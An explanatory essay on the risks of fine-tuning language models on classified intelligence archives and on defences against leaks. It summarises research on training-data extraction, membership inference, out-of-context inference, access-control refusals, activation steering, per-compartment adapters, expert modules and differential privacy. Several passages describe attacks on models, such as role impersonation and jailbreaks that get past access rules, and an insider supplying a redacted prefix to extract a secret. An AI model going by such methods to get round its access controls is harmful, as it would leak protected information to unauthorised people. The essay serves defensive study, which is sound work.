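Suppose a spy has 10,000 passages and wants to find the ten that an agency used to train Llama 2. If the agency used full fine-tuning, the attack would find all ten but also flag about 100 others. A stricter threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate would still catch 98.1% of the real ones, so about half of the flagged passages would be genuine. If the agency trained an adapter instead, the stricter threshold would catch only 4.3%, and the spy would probably find none of the ten. Against an adapter this small, the attack is nearly useless for searching through many candidate passages, though it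 could still somewhat strengthen an already strong suspicion about one document.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, also found that the adapter's advantage shrinks as models grow. They used a simpler attack on models trained on Wikipedia text. With full fine-tuning, the attack's AUC rose from 0.60 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.99 for the largest, and to almost exactly 1 for Llama 2. With adapters, it stayed slightly below 0.5, no better than guessing, for every model up to 1.5 billion weights, but reached 0.79 for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

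The same study tested methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a few artificial tokens, or similar vectors, that steer the model. Against these methods, the attack did no better than guessing at any size on Wikipedia text, but its AUC reached 0.63 on a task of turning structured facts into sentences. Such methods can steer a model towards a task it can nearly do already, but they may not teach it much that is new, such as how to read images from a secret satellite.

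Where engineers put an adapter also affects how much a model memorizes. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, trained Llama 2 on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects. The AUC was as low as 0.68 when the adapter changed the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and reached 0.83 when it changed the matrices that determine what information the model takes from those tokens. Larger adapters memorized more, up to a rank of about 50. Hou and colleagues' adapters changed only the first kind of matrix, which may partly explain why they found so little memorization in small models.

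In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) report the most reassuring result for adapters. They trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers, repeating each sample up to 20 times, and had each model write 1,000 texts. They then used plagiarism-detection software to compare these texts with the training papers. The software found paraphrases of the training data in more than half of the texts after full fine-tuning with 20 copies of each sample, but almost nothing after adapter training with any number of copies.

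This result is compatible with the Enron test, in which adapters reproduced 94.4% of the phone numbers that appeared five times, because the two experiments used different methods. Wang and Li started each text with only a special start token, while Al Sahili and colleagues supplied the real email up to the phone number. A model that has learned to link a particular email to a particular number will probably never produce that number if it starts from nothing and writes about something else. The plagiarism software also looked for whole passages, whereas the Enron attack needed only a few digits. An agency could get a perfect score with Wang and Li's method and still have a model that reveals secrets to anyone with the right opening words.

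Details of the training run can also affect how much an adapter memorizes. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining many examples into one long training sequence greatly reduced memorization in adapters. An adapter may also memorize less partly because it learns less. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that adapters offered meaningful protection, but it cites work suggesting that this protection is unreliable when the adapter must perform as well as a fully fine-tuned model. An agency that kept enlarging an adapter until it was good enough for analysts could lose much of the protection.

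### Asking a thousand times

Most of these tests allow the attacker one attempt, but a chatbot's user can ask again. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. If one query reveals a secret with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent queries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

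1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance *p* that a single query reveals the secret is 0.001, an analyst who asks 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of seeing it at least once. After 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A tester who asked ten times and found nothing would have had only a 1% chance of discovering the leak.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched. They also found a passage that the usual test misses. When the model always took its most likely token, it reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, got the 37th wrong, though the correct token was its second most likely, and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of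 the time, so ten attempts would have an 83% chance of producing it at least once.

Testers can find such cases without running thousands of queries. They can give the model the prefix and the real suffix together, then multiply the probabilities of each suffix token to get the probability of the whole suffix. An agency that trained a model on secret reports could do this for every report, because it has the originals.

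An attacker has to recognise the right answer. At *p* = 0.001, a thousand replies about the harbour pilot might include one correct name and hundreds of wrong ones, some of which might appear more often than the correct one. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check a phone number or a credit card number by other means. A foreign intelligence service could likewise put 50 named pilots under surveillance. A curious colleague could not do that, and a thousand questions about one pilot would look very strange in the log.

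Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Two thousand analysts might together ask a thousand innocent questions about Port Velm in a year, and one analyst might get the pilot's name in a reply without knowing it was real.

### What a model holds and what it readily produces

A failed extraction does not show that a secret is absent from the weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. Extracting a passage shows that the model memorized it, but the model may also have memorized many passages that nobody has managed to extract.

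Further training can make a model reveal earlier training data that it did not reveal before. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that OpenAI had used in earlier training. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports similar results for private data. Training a small adapter was enough to recover a substantial amount, and full fine-tuning recovered more than the adapter did from some models and less from others. A model that reveals nothing when an agency tests it might therefore reveal secrets after the agency fine-tunes it again, even on harmless training manuals, so the agency would have to repeat the tests after every update.

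Experiments can also find memorization where there is none. Cooper wrote the paper to criticise *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which also used fine-tuning to recover text from earlier training, in this case from copyrighted books. By its main measure, a model had memorized as much as 85–90% of a book. But the measure counted any match of five words in a row, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could have produced some of the matches by rearranging words from the prompt.

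Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. But the study lacked a negative control, in which researchers run the same test on books the model can't have seen. Without one, nobody knows how much of the 85–90% came from chance and the prompts.

Secrets are often much shorter than 37 words, so a strict minimum length would miss many of the most important leaks. A leak should be judged by how hard the answer is to guess. A model is very unlikely to guess ten random digits, but if asked about early March, it could easily guess the night of 3 March. A question that mentions a harbour pilot also gives away half the secret. A good test for leaks from the Port Velm report would put the same questions to a second model, trained on everything except that report, and measure how much more often the first model was right.

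The test should also include any retrieval system that analysts will use with the model. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely three models were to continue each of 50,000 passages of web text correctly, with and without another document in front of it. The extra document prevented more extractions than it caused. But many passages remained extractable whatever came before them, especially when the prefix was long, and a few became extractable only with the extra document. The study set a low bar, counting a 32-token suffix as extractable if the model gave it a probability above roughly one in nine million. Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that a model will stop drawing on its training data because it has a relevant file to read.

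### How intelligence files differ from the test data

An important fact is usually repeated across several intelligence documents. An officer sends the harbour pilot's story to headquarters, an analyst quotes it in an assessment, and a shorter version goes into a morning briefing. The training set might end up with 15 accounts of the same night. Deleting exact duplicates would remove none of them, because each is worded differently. The experiments don't establish how much this kind of repetition affects recovery. It is less extreme than copying an entire email five times, but the same pilot, port and launchers would appear together in every account, unlike a doctor's name scattered through unrelated records.

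Outsiders would find extraction harder than the Enron researchers did, because they don't have the reports from which to take the real prefixes and normally can't reach a model on a classified network. The size of the archive may offer a little protection, though Ilić and colleagues found that their attack weakened only gradually when they increased the training set from 10,000 passages to 250,000. Limiting training to one pass through the data wouldn't be enough protection either. In one of their tests of full fine-tuning, the attack detected 54% of training passages after a single pass, compared with 90% after three.

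Insiders are much better placed to extract secrets. The colleague who has a Top Secret clearance but isn't in TALLOW knows how such reports begin, which abbreviations they use and what usually comes next. She may even have the exact prefix if an office has sent her the Port Velm report without its paragraph about the pilot, because the two remaining paragraphs come immediately before the secret in the full report. Pasting them into the model and asking it to continue is the same attack that recovered the Enron phone numbers. Szep and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, with partial access to the training data, such as medical records with the names removed. They found that success rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens, and two paragraphs would be longer than that.

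Sharing redacted reports therefore creates a risk for an agency that has trained a model on the full versions. The agency could train only on the redacted versions, but then the model would not learn directly from the most sensitive paragraphs.

### Facts that no document states

A model may also work out a fact that is missing from every document in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by calling Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers made the distances slightly inaccurate so that the model could not match them to figures it remembered. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using 5,045 training examples for each.

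None of the training examples mentioned Paris or France. Yet when the researchers asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there, the models answered correctly much more often than by chance. The prompts contained no distances, and the models didn't write out any reasoning.

The team found similar results in other tasks. A model trained on the results of individual coin flips could tell which coins were biased. Another, trained on pairs of numbers, could state the rule connecting them, such as dividing by three and rounding down. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the team gave to both. But success was uneven, and the models never learned some of the rules. Both models are now old, and these experiments don't show how well the best models of 2026 would do.

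*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this idea by studying whether models can use facts from earlier training to explain new examples. It also summarises research in which models learned to describe a behaviour after training only on instances of it, and other research in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable. If an intelligence agency trained a model on thousands of decisions about which phones to tap, the model might be able to state the policy behind them. A model trained on reports from numbered informants might learn which informants are usually right, a judgement that agencies guard closely.

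This kind of inference gets around several of the protections. The user can ask a question without supplying a prefix. Searching the model's answers for copied text will find nothing, because there is no original text to match. Removing the paragraph about the pilot from the training set may not be enough if other reports contain the port's duty rosters, the dates of the pilot's trips abroad and the dates on which new intelligence arrived. A retrieval system could combine the same clues, but it would keep a list of the documents it used.

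These experiments are somewhat reassuring about informants, because Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of examples about each city, and few informants leave thousands of traces in an archive. However, they didn't try to find the smallest number that would work. A submarine, a radar or a satellite can leave millions of traces. A model trained on years of sensor records might infer where a submarine usually patrols or how small an object a satellite can see, even if no analyst ever wrote either fact down. Training also has its biggest advantage over retrieval on this kind of bulk data.

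## Attempts to enforce clearances inside a single model

Brian Raymond of Unstructured, a former CIA analyst, explained the problem to German by imagining himself as an analyst working on Iraq. Such an analyst has no reason to read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology, and the agency is safer because "everyone stays in their swim lane". But if his AI assistant has learned all the agency's secrets, he can ask it for the real names of informants in Asia, and compartmentalization no longer protects those informants. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues call leaks of training data to unauthorized users a critical risk when companies fine-tune models on internal files, in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025).

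Computers that hold classified files apply a rule that security engineers call "no read up", which dates from the 1970s. A user *u* may open a file *f* only if

level(*u*) ≥ level(*f*) and compartments(*f*) ⊆ compartments(*u*)

When someone tries to open a file, the computer checks that her clearance is at least as high as the file's classification level and that she belongs to every compartment the file belongs to. But no particular weight in a trained model belongs to a particular report, so the computer could apply this check only to the model as a whole. The model would belong to every compartment in its training set, and hardly anyone would be allowed to use it.

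Some researchers leave the secret in the weights and try to stop the model from revealing it to the wrong person. Others divide the weights so that each user's questions are processed using only weights trained on material that user may see. Suppose that training on the Port Velm report raised the probability of "March" after the words "unloaded the launchers on the night of 3" from 0.08 to 0.9. With the first approach, the probability is still 0.9 when the colleague outside TALLOW asks her question, and something else has to keep the date out of the reply. With the second, her question goes through weights that never trained on the report, so the probability is 0.08 however she words it.

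### Training a model to refuse

The simplest idea is to tell the model who is asking and train it to refuse when that person lacks permission. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), using Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. For each of 233 databases, they created four roles, ranging from one that could see everything to one that could see only a few tables. The model received a question, a description of the database, the user's identity and the access policy. It then had to either write a database query to answer the question or refuse.

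The researchers trained adapters for two small models on examples from Spider. They scored refusals using F1, which is 1 if the model refuses every forbidden request and no permitted ones. The better model scored 0.93 on new Spider questions but only 0.66 on BIRD, which has more complicated databases and longer policies. Wrongly permitted requests on BIRD rose from 8% with short policies to 20% with medium ones and 40% with the longest, which averaged about 22,700 characters. An intelligence agency's full access rules would be much longer.

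With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, adding a second model to check the first one's queries raised the score on BIRD from 0.70 to 0.85, but the pair still wrongly permitted 33% of requests under the longest policies. Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote all or part of the forbidden query anyway. The best models of 2026 would presumably make fewer mistakes. However, these error rates come from ordinary questions, and the paper reports no tests with users trying to trick the model.

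An agency that had trained a model on its secrets would have a harder problem. Klisura and colleagues could give the model an exact list of permitted tables and columns, but nobody can list everything a model has learned from thousands of reports. Their data also stayed in a database, whose own permissions can block a forbidden query. There is no such second check when the secrets are in the weights, so a single answer that the model should have refused to give is a leak.

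To train a model to refuse questions about secrets in its weights, engineers would have to write sample questions about each secret and the right response for each type of user. They would miss some secrets, and they could hardly write examples for facts that the model inferred but no report states, as when GPT-3.5 identified "City 50337" as Paris. A refusal can also reveal information. If the model discusses the pilots of every harbour except Port Velm, an uncleared user can infer that there may be a secret about the pilots there.

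A user might also falsely claim to belong to TALLOW. To address this, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, in *sudoLLM*, use software to add a subtle signal to each question based on the user's access rights. They train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal shows that the user is authorized. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) makes the permission check part of the model's written reasoning. Both methods might make refusals more reliable, but the secret remains in the model's weights.

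Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Permissioned LLMs* that this kind of protection is inadequate because "access control is absolute", so a method that works only with some probability isn't good enough. They point out that users can override a model's instructions with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions, and they found that putting access rules in the prompt was ineffective. If a person outside TALLOW tries to open the report a thousand times, the file store will refuse every time, but a model that refuses 99.9% of the time would probably reveal the contents at least once. That is a reason to hold the model to this strict standard, even though agencies already accept some risk that one of the forty people in TALLOW will talk.

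### Steering the calculation

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues in China found that if they put the same question to a model under different permissions, the activations in its middle layers formed separate clusters. They used these clusters to control the model's answers without any training.

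They first average the activations from sample questions for each permission *p*, which gives a typical point *c*ₚ called an anchor. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far its activations *h* are from the anchor for her permission. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the software stops the answer and refuses. In between, it changes the activations to

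*h* + α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − *h*)

The first added term pulls the activations towards what she may see. The second pushes them away from the anchor of each permission *j* that she lacks. The numbers α and β set the strength of the pull and the push.

The team tested three models of 7 or 8 billion weights on questions about a company with five departments, such as finance and legal. In the attacks, users pretended to have a different role. About 90% of attacks succeeded with no access rules, 28–31% with the rules in the prompt, and 8–10% with steering. Two of the models took 10–14% longer to answer, and the third took 25% longer.

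Steering blocked about two thirds of the attacks that got past written rules. But an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. One person's tricks tend to resemble each other, which would lower the odds, but a persistent user would also learn from failures, which would raise them. The test also used general-purpose models without further training. It showed that steering can keep an answer within one department's business, but not that it can withhold a particular fact the model has memorized.

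In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, looked more closely at how permissions change the activations. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the change. They trained a small module that adjusts the activations only along directions like these and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. On medical records with four job roles and four permission levels for each, between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed information they shouldn't have. At 2.5%, if 2,000 analysts each asked one question that touched on restricted material, about 50 would receive some of it.

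In this test, the restricted information was in documents that the model received with the question. An agency can often protect such information better by removing the restricted paragraphs before the model reads them. Steering would be more useful for secrets in the weights, which an agency can't filter out this way, but this experiment doesn't show how well steering would protect them.

### An adapter for each compartment

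Jayaraman and colleagues instead divide the weights by training a separate adapter on each security domain, their term for a body of data with the same access rules. For an agency, TALLOW would be one domain. The base model never trains on the protected data. When a user asks a question, ordinary software looks up her permissions and activates only the adapters she is entitled to use.

Jayaraman and colleagues consider an answer properly controlled if the model produced it using only the base weights and the adapters for the user's own domains. They prove that their designs meet this condition, assuming that users can't tamper with their credentials. A user can't activate an adapter for a domain she isn't cleared for by rewording her question, so the tricks that work against refusals and steering don't work here. To activate one, she would have to steal someone's login or find a fault in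 the software that chooses the adapters.

It also assumes that each document is in the right domain. If somebody quoted the harbour pilot's story in a briefing outside TALLOW, the adapter trained on that briefing could learn it, and everyone with access to that adapter could ask about it. A file store has the same weakness, but a security officer can search the files for the misplaced briefing and delete it.

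The researchers also designed an audit to catch faults in the software. The auditor asks the same question about a domain twice, first logged in as a user with access to that domain and then as a user with access only to others. If the software works, the results should differ. One version compares the quality of the answers, and another uses membership inference to test whether the active adapter was trained on the domain's data. The team trained adapters for two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on five public datasets. With the team's most effective membership inference method, the audit identified the active adapter almost perfectly.

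That result shows that the switching works, but not that an adapter protects secrets from the people allowed to use it. The membership test works because each adapter reveals which texts it trained on. This leakage is acceptable if everyone in the domain may read all of its files. It would be a problem if an agency trained one adapter for several compartments to save money.

### Ten compartments, 1,024 combinations

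Many analysts have access to more than one compartment. Each analyst is either in or out of each compartment, so *n* compartments allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of access. Ten compartments allow up to 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow up to more than a million. These totals include access to no compartments, for which the base model is enough.

The agency could train a separate model for each combination, using all the data that combination covers. For a model the size of GPT-3, 1,024 full copies would take up about 358 terabytes. Adapters would be far more practical. If each had one ten-thousandth as many weights as the full model, all 1,024 would take up about 36 gigabytes.

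Training the adapters would be the larger expense. Each compartment appears in 512 of the 1,024 combinations, so the agency would have to train on TALLOW's files 512 times instead of once. Whenever the agency added an important new report to TALLOW or withdrew an old one, engineers would have to update 512 adapters.

In practice an agency would need far fewer adapters. Two thousand analysts can have at most 2,000 combinations of access, and many would share the same one. Jayaraman and colleagues also expect the real number to be much smaller than the maximum. But an analyst who joined a compartment might have a new combination, and would then have to wait for an adapter. Two analysts sharing a session should get only the compartments they both belong to, which could also be a new combination.

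Alternatively, the agency could train only ten adapters and combine them as needed. Jayaraman and colleagues tried running the adapters side by side and averaging their outputs, and also merging their weights into a single adapter. Both methods preserve the guarantee, because they never include an adapter the user isn't entitled to, but they make the model less useful.

This table gives results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, when a user had access to two domains. Each figure is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the adapters for the right domains instead of adapters for other domains.

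| Test data | Two adapters averaged | Two adapters merged | One adapter trained on both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous science and hacking) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

On the news articles, activating the right pair of adapters together hardly helped. The adapters interfere with each other because each was trained on the base model without the other. When both are active, each changes the other's inputs in later layers.

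With more than two domains, averaging caused what the researchers call a "catastrophic" loss of performance. Merging held up better but also got worse as the number of domains grew. An adapter trained on the combined data still worked well with more than four domains. The paper acknowledges that the approach becomes either inaccurate or expensive beyond a handful of domains, and that it doesn't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. Intelligence agencies have many more compartments than that, and the compartments overlap a great deal.

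Even if separately trained adapters combined perfectly, the agency would lose some of the benefit of training. Suppose one compartment's files contain the movements of cargo ships and another's contain missile tests. A user with both adapters could ask about each and look for a connection, but only an adapter trained on both sets of records together could learn a faint pattern linking them. That adapter might also infer something more sensitive than either compartment's files, and the agency would not want everyone who belongs to both compartments to see it.

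### Expert modules that software can leave out

Larger modules can work together better if their developers train them for it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used a type of model called a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. If *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* for a token's activations *x*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the share the router gives it, the block's output is

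*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *M*ᵢ(*x*)

where the sum covers only the experts that the router has chosen. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner of private data starts with the same public model and adds one new expert. The owner then trains the new expert on the private data, alongside the public expert, whose weights stay fixed. Because all the new experts learn to cooperate with the same public expert, they can also work with each other, even though no owner has seen another's data.

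Each owner also trains the part of the router that decides when to use the new expert. When the software leaves out an expert and its part of the router, it leaves out all the weights trained on that owner's data, so, as with adapters, a clever prompt can't bring them back. Shi and colleagues considered individual users' permissions as well as owners' wishes. One of their examples is a coding assistant that should draw only on the internal software that the engineer using it is allowed to see.

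The team trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens of a different type of data, such as news, computer code or mathematics. These datasets stood in for private ones. The combined model averaged 52.4 out of 100 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the combined model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

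Keeping the data apart reduced performance only slightly. In a smaller test with three new experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, the joint model scored 46.3.

One optional step slightly weakens the separation. To improve the router, an owner can pick public documents that resemble the private data, and the developers use them to adjust every expert's part of the router together. If they later remove that owner's expert, the remaining parts of the router may still contain a faint trace of which public documents the owner picked. The trace would probably be useless to a spy, but an agency that wanted a strict guarantee could skip the step, which would lower the full model's average score by about one point.

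Shi and colleagues also tested whether a user could extract an expert's training data while that expert was active. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, compared with 1.6% from a copy of the public model further trained on only the mathematics data. They extracted 0.1% from the original public model, which had never trained on this data, probably because some of the text was predictable.

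These rates would matter if some people could use an expert without being entitled to read its training data. The test counted only long matches, so it would have missed a leaked name or date. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model.

This design suits large collections better than small compartments. If TALLOW had 5,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each, its 5 million tokens would be one ten-thousandth of what each FlexOlmo expert trained on. An expert has about 4 billion weights, enough to memorize many of the reports word for word, and it would learn little else from such a small collection.

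The three American nuclear laboratories have more suitable collections. They average their models' weights, so nobody can later switch off what Sandia's documents contributed. If each laboratory had a separate expert, Sandia could withhold its own from Los Alamos staff who lacked permission, but those staff would get none of the benefit the laboratories hoped to gain by sharing a model.

For a compartment of forty people, a document store with permission filters would usually be better than training a separate expert. An agency could still train a few large experts on broad collections that many analysts are cleared to see, such as the images from one satellite programme, and have the model look up TALLOW's reports only for people in TALLOW.

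## Keeping a secret out of the weights, or removing it afterwards

Separate adapters and expert modules limit who can query a set of weights, but anyone allowed to use those weights may still be able to extract secrets. An agency can reduce that risk by controlling what the model learns. This is easiest before training, while the secret is still text that someone can find and edit.

### Cleaning and replacing the reports

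Names are harder to remove than phone numbers because they don't follow a fixed pattern. Szep and colleagues used text-matching rules and a language model to mark the names in their German hospital records, then checked the results by hand. Names would be even harder to remove from an intelligence archive, since a foreign name may have several English spellings and an informant may also have a code name.

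A report can also identify people without naming them. For example, mentioning the harbour pilot on duty at Port Velm on the night of 3 March identifies that person if only one pilot was working. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which simple anonymization gave too little protection. Unlike a hospital, an agency already marks its paragraphs by classification, so software can cut every paragraph marked (TS), though clues to the pilot's identity may remain elsewhere.

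Removing duplicates also helps. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 2 billion weights on 50 email addresses and phone numbers, varying the number of copies of each. When prompted with the text that came before each one, the model produced none of them after training on one copy, 36% after five copies and 90% after ten. Deleting exact copies takes almost no effort, but it would miss the 15 differently worded accounts of the pilot's story. Software can look for passages with similar meanings, as retrieval systems do, but an editor would have to decide which details to keep.

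The agency could instead train on invented reports. A language model could write thousands of them, with the right abbreviations and layout, about ports and pilots that don't exist. Security officers could read these reports before training, which they can't do with weights. But to write realistic reports, the language model would need real ones in its training data or context, and it might copy details from them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) is a guide to generating synthetic data with differential privacy, which limits how much any one real report can affect the invented ones. The same limit applies to a model trained only on the invented reports.

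### What differential privacy promises

A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Suppose *D* includes the Port Velm report and *D*′ is the same training set without it. *M*(*D*) is the model trained on *D*. Training involves random choices, so it can produce different weights each time, and P is the probability over those choices. *S* could be all the models that answer "a harbour pilot" when someone asks who saw the launchers. ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the report can make that outcome, so a smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

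With ε = 2, *e*^ε is about 7.4. If training without the report had a 1% chance of producing a model that gives this answer, training with the report could raise the chance to at most 7.4%, plus δ. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so the limit would be above 100% and would rule nothing out.

The usual method changes the way training software updates the weights. For each example *i*, the software calculates the gradient *g*ᵢ, which determines how that example would change the weights. It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C*, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise:

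*g* = (1/*B*) · [Σᵢ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + σ*C* · *z*]

*B* is the number of examples in the batch, *z* is a list of random numbers, and σ sets the amount of noise. The limit stops one report from moving the weights very far, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the report moved them at all. The model can still learn a pattern found in thousands of reports, because the pattern's effects add up while the noise tends to cancel out.

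### Google's VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the privacy settings as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team used batches of about 518,000 text sequences to keep the added noise small relative to the useful signal.

They then ran the usual extraction test on about a million samples of the model's training data and found no memorization, even when they allowed the model's output to differ from the original by up to 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorized some text.

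The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last row comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who had the models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of the models' claims that the real Wikipedia article supported.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
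| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Supported claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and colleagues consider VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The result in the last row is worse than that suggests, because the Wikipedia articles date from after 2020 and GPT-2 could not have trained on them. VaultGemma probably did, yet it wrote about their subjects hardly any more accurately than GPT-2.

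### A secret in twenty reports

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long report would span several sequences, and each counts as a separate record. Repeats of a sequence also count separately, and the developers deliberately used some documents as many as seven times.

Suppose 20 records mention the harbour pilot. Removing one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to *e*^ε, so removing *k* records can change it by up to *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 2 and *k* = 20, the factor is *e*^40, or about 235 quadrillion. An outcome with a probability of one in 235 quadrillion without the 20 records could become certain with them, and the guarantee would still hold. It therefore puts no useful limit on what the model could reveal about the pilot. The allowance for failure also grows, to *k* · *e*^((*k*−1)ε) · δ, which exceeds 1 at 12 records with VaultGemma's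 settings.

To restore a guarantee of ε = 2 for all 20 records together, the agency would need ε = 0.1 for each one, which takes much more noise. It could also define a record more broadly. The guide to synthetic data recommends protecting everything that comes from one user, or an even larger unit, whenever possible, but warns that very large units make differential privacy much harder to achieve.

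For an intelligence agency, the natural unit to protect would be everything about one informant. Staff would have to find every report that mentions him, and a report about a meeting of three informants would belong to three units. If the agency tried to protect whole compartments instead, a training set drawn from 50 compartments would count as only 50 records, and the model could learn almost nothing from them because of the noise.

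Even when applied without error, differential privacy lets a model learn what many records have in common. If thousands of sensor records together reveal where a submarine patrols, a privacy guarantee for each record will not keep the patrol area secret.

### Private fine-tuning in practice

A model with an empty guarantee may still not leak. Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights with ε = 5, using up to 50 copies of each secret. For 50 copies, the formal limit is a factor of *e*^250. None of their 9,600 attempts recovered a secret, including the 960 on secrets with 50 copies. Ten random samples per secret also recovered nothing. The noise was essential, because limiting the gradients without it reduced leakage from some models but raised one model's recovery rate at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

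The protection made the models less accurate. One test asked whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, private fine-tuning lowered the score from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 and from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2. VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, also describes the loss of quality as substantial and tries to reduce it by using private synthetic data to choose which parts of a model to train. According to *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), some fine-tuning methods lose so much quality under private training that they are unsuitable for it.

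Private training seems to prevent leaks partly by keeping the model from learning facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, making 15 passes through data that repeated each fact up to 60 times. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them. This could suit an agency that wants the weights to supply skills and a retrieval system to supply facts.

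However, a privately trained model may make false claims about what it failed to learn. The same researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. When the model wrote about those AI topics, the real articles supported 38% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the new articles, scored 33%.

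Results on real records are harder to interpret. Szep and colleagues report that even their best methods reduced direct memorization of patients' and doctors' names by only about 40%. When given the first letter of each name, the ordinary fine-tuned model produced 46 correct names on average, and the privately trained one produced 27. But the model produced 25 before it was trained on any hospital records. Many of the 27 names may therefore have been guesses, which no training method can prevent.

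Models trained with the same ε can also leak different amounts. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested how well an attacker could tell which texts were in the fine-tuning data. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.78 when the texts resembled the model's original training data and 0.73 when they did not (0.5 is random guessing). Intelligence reports may resemble little on the public internet, which would protect them slightly better. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that even models with identical ε and δ can leak very different amounts, depending on other training settings.

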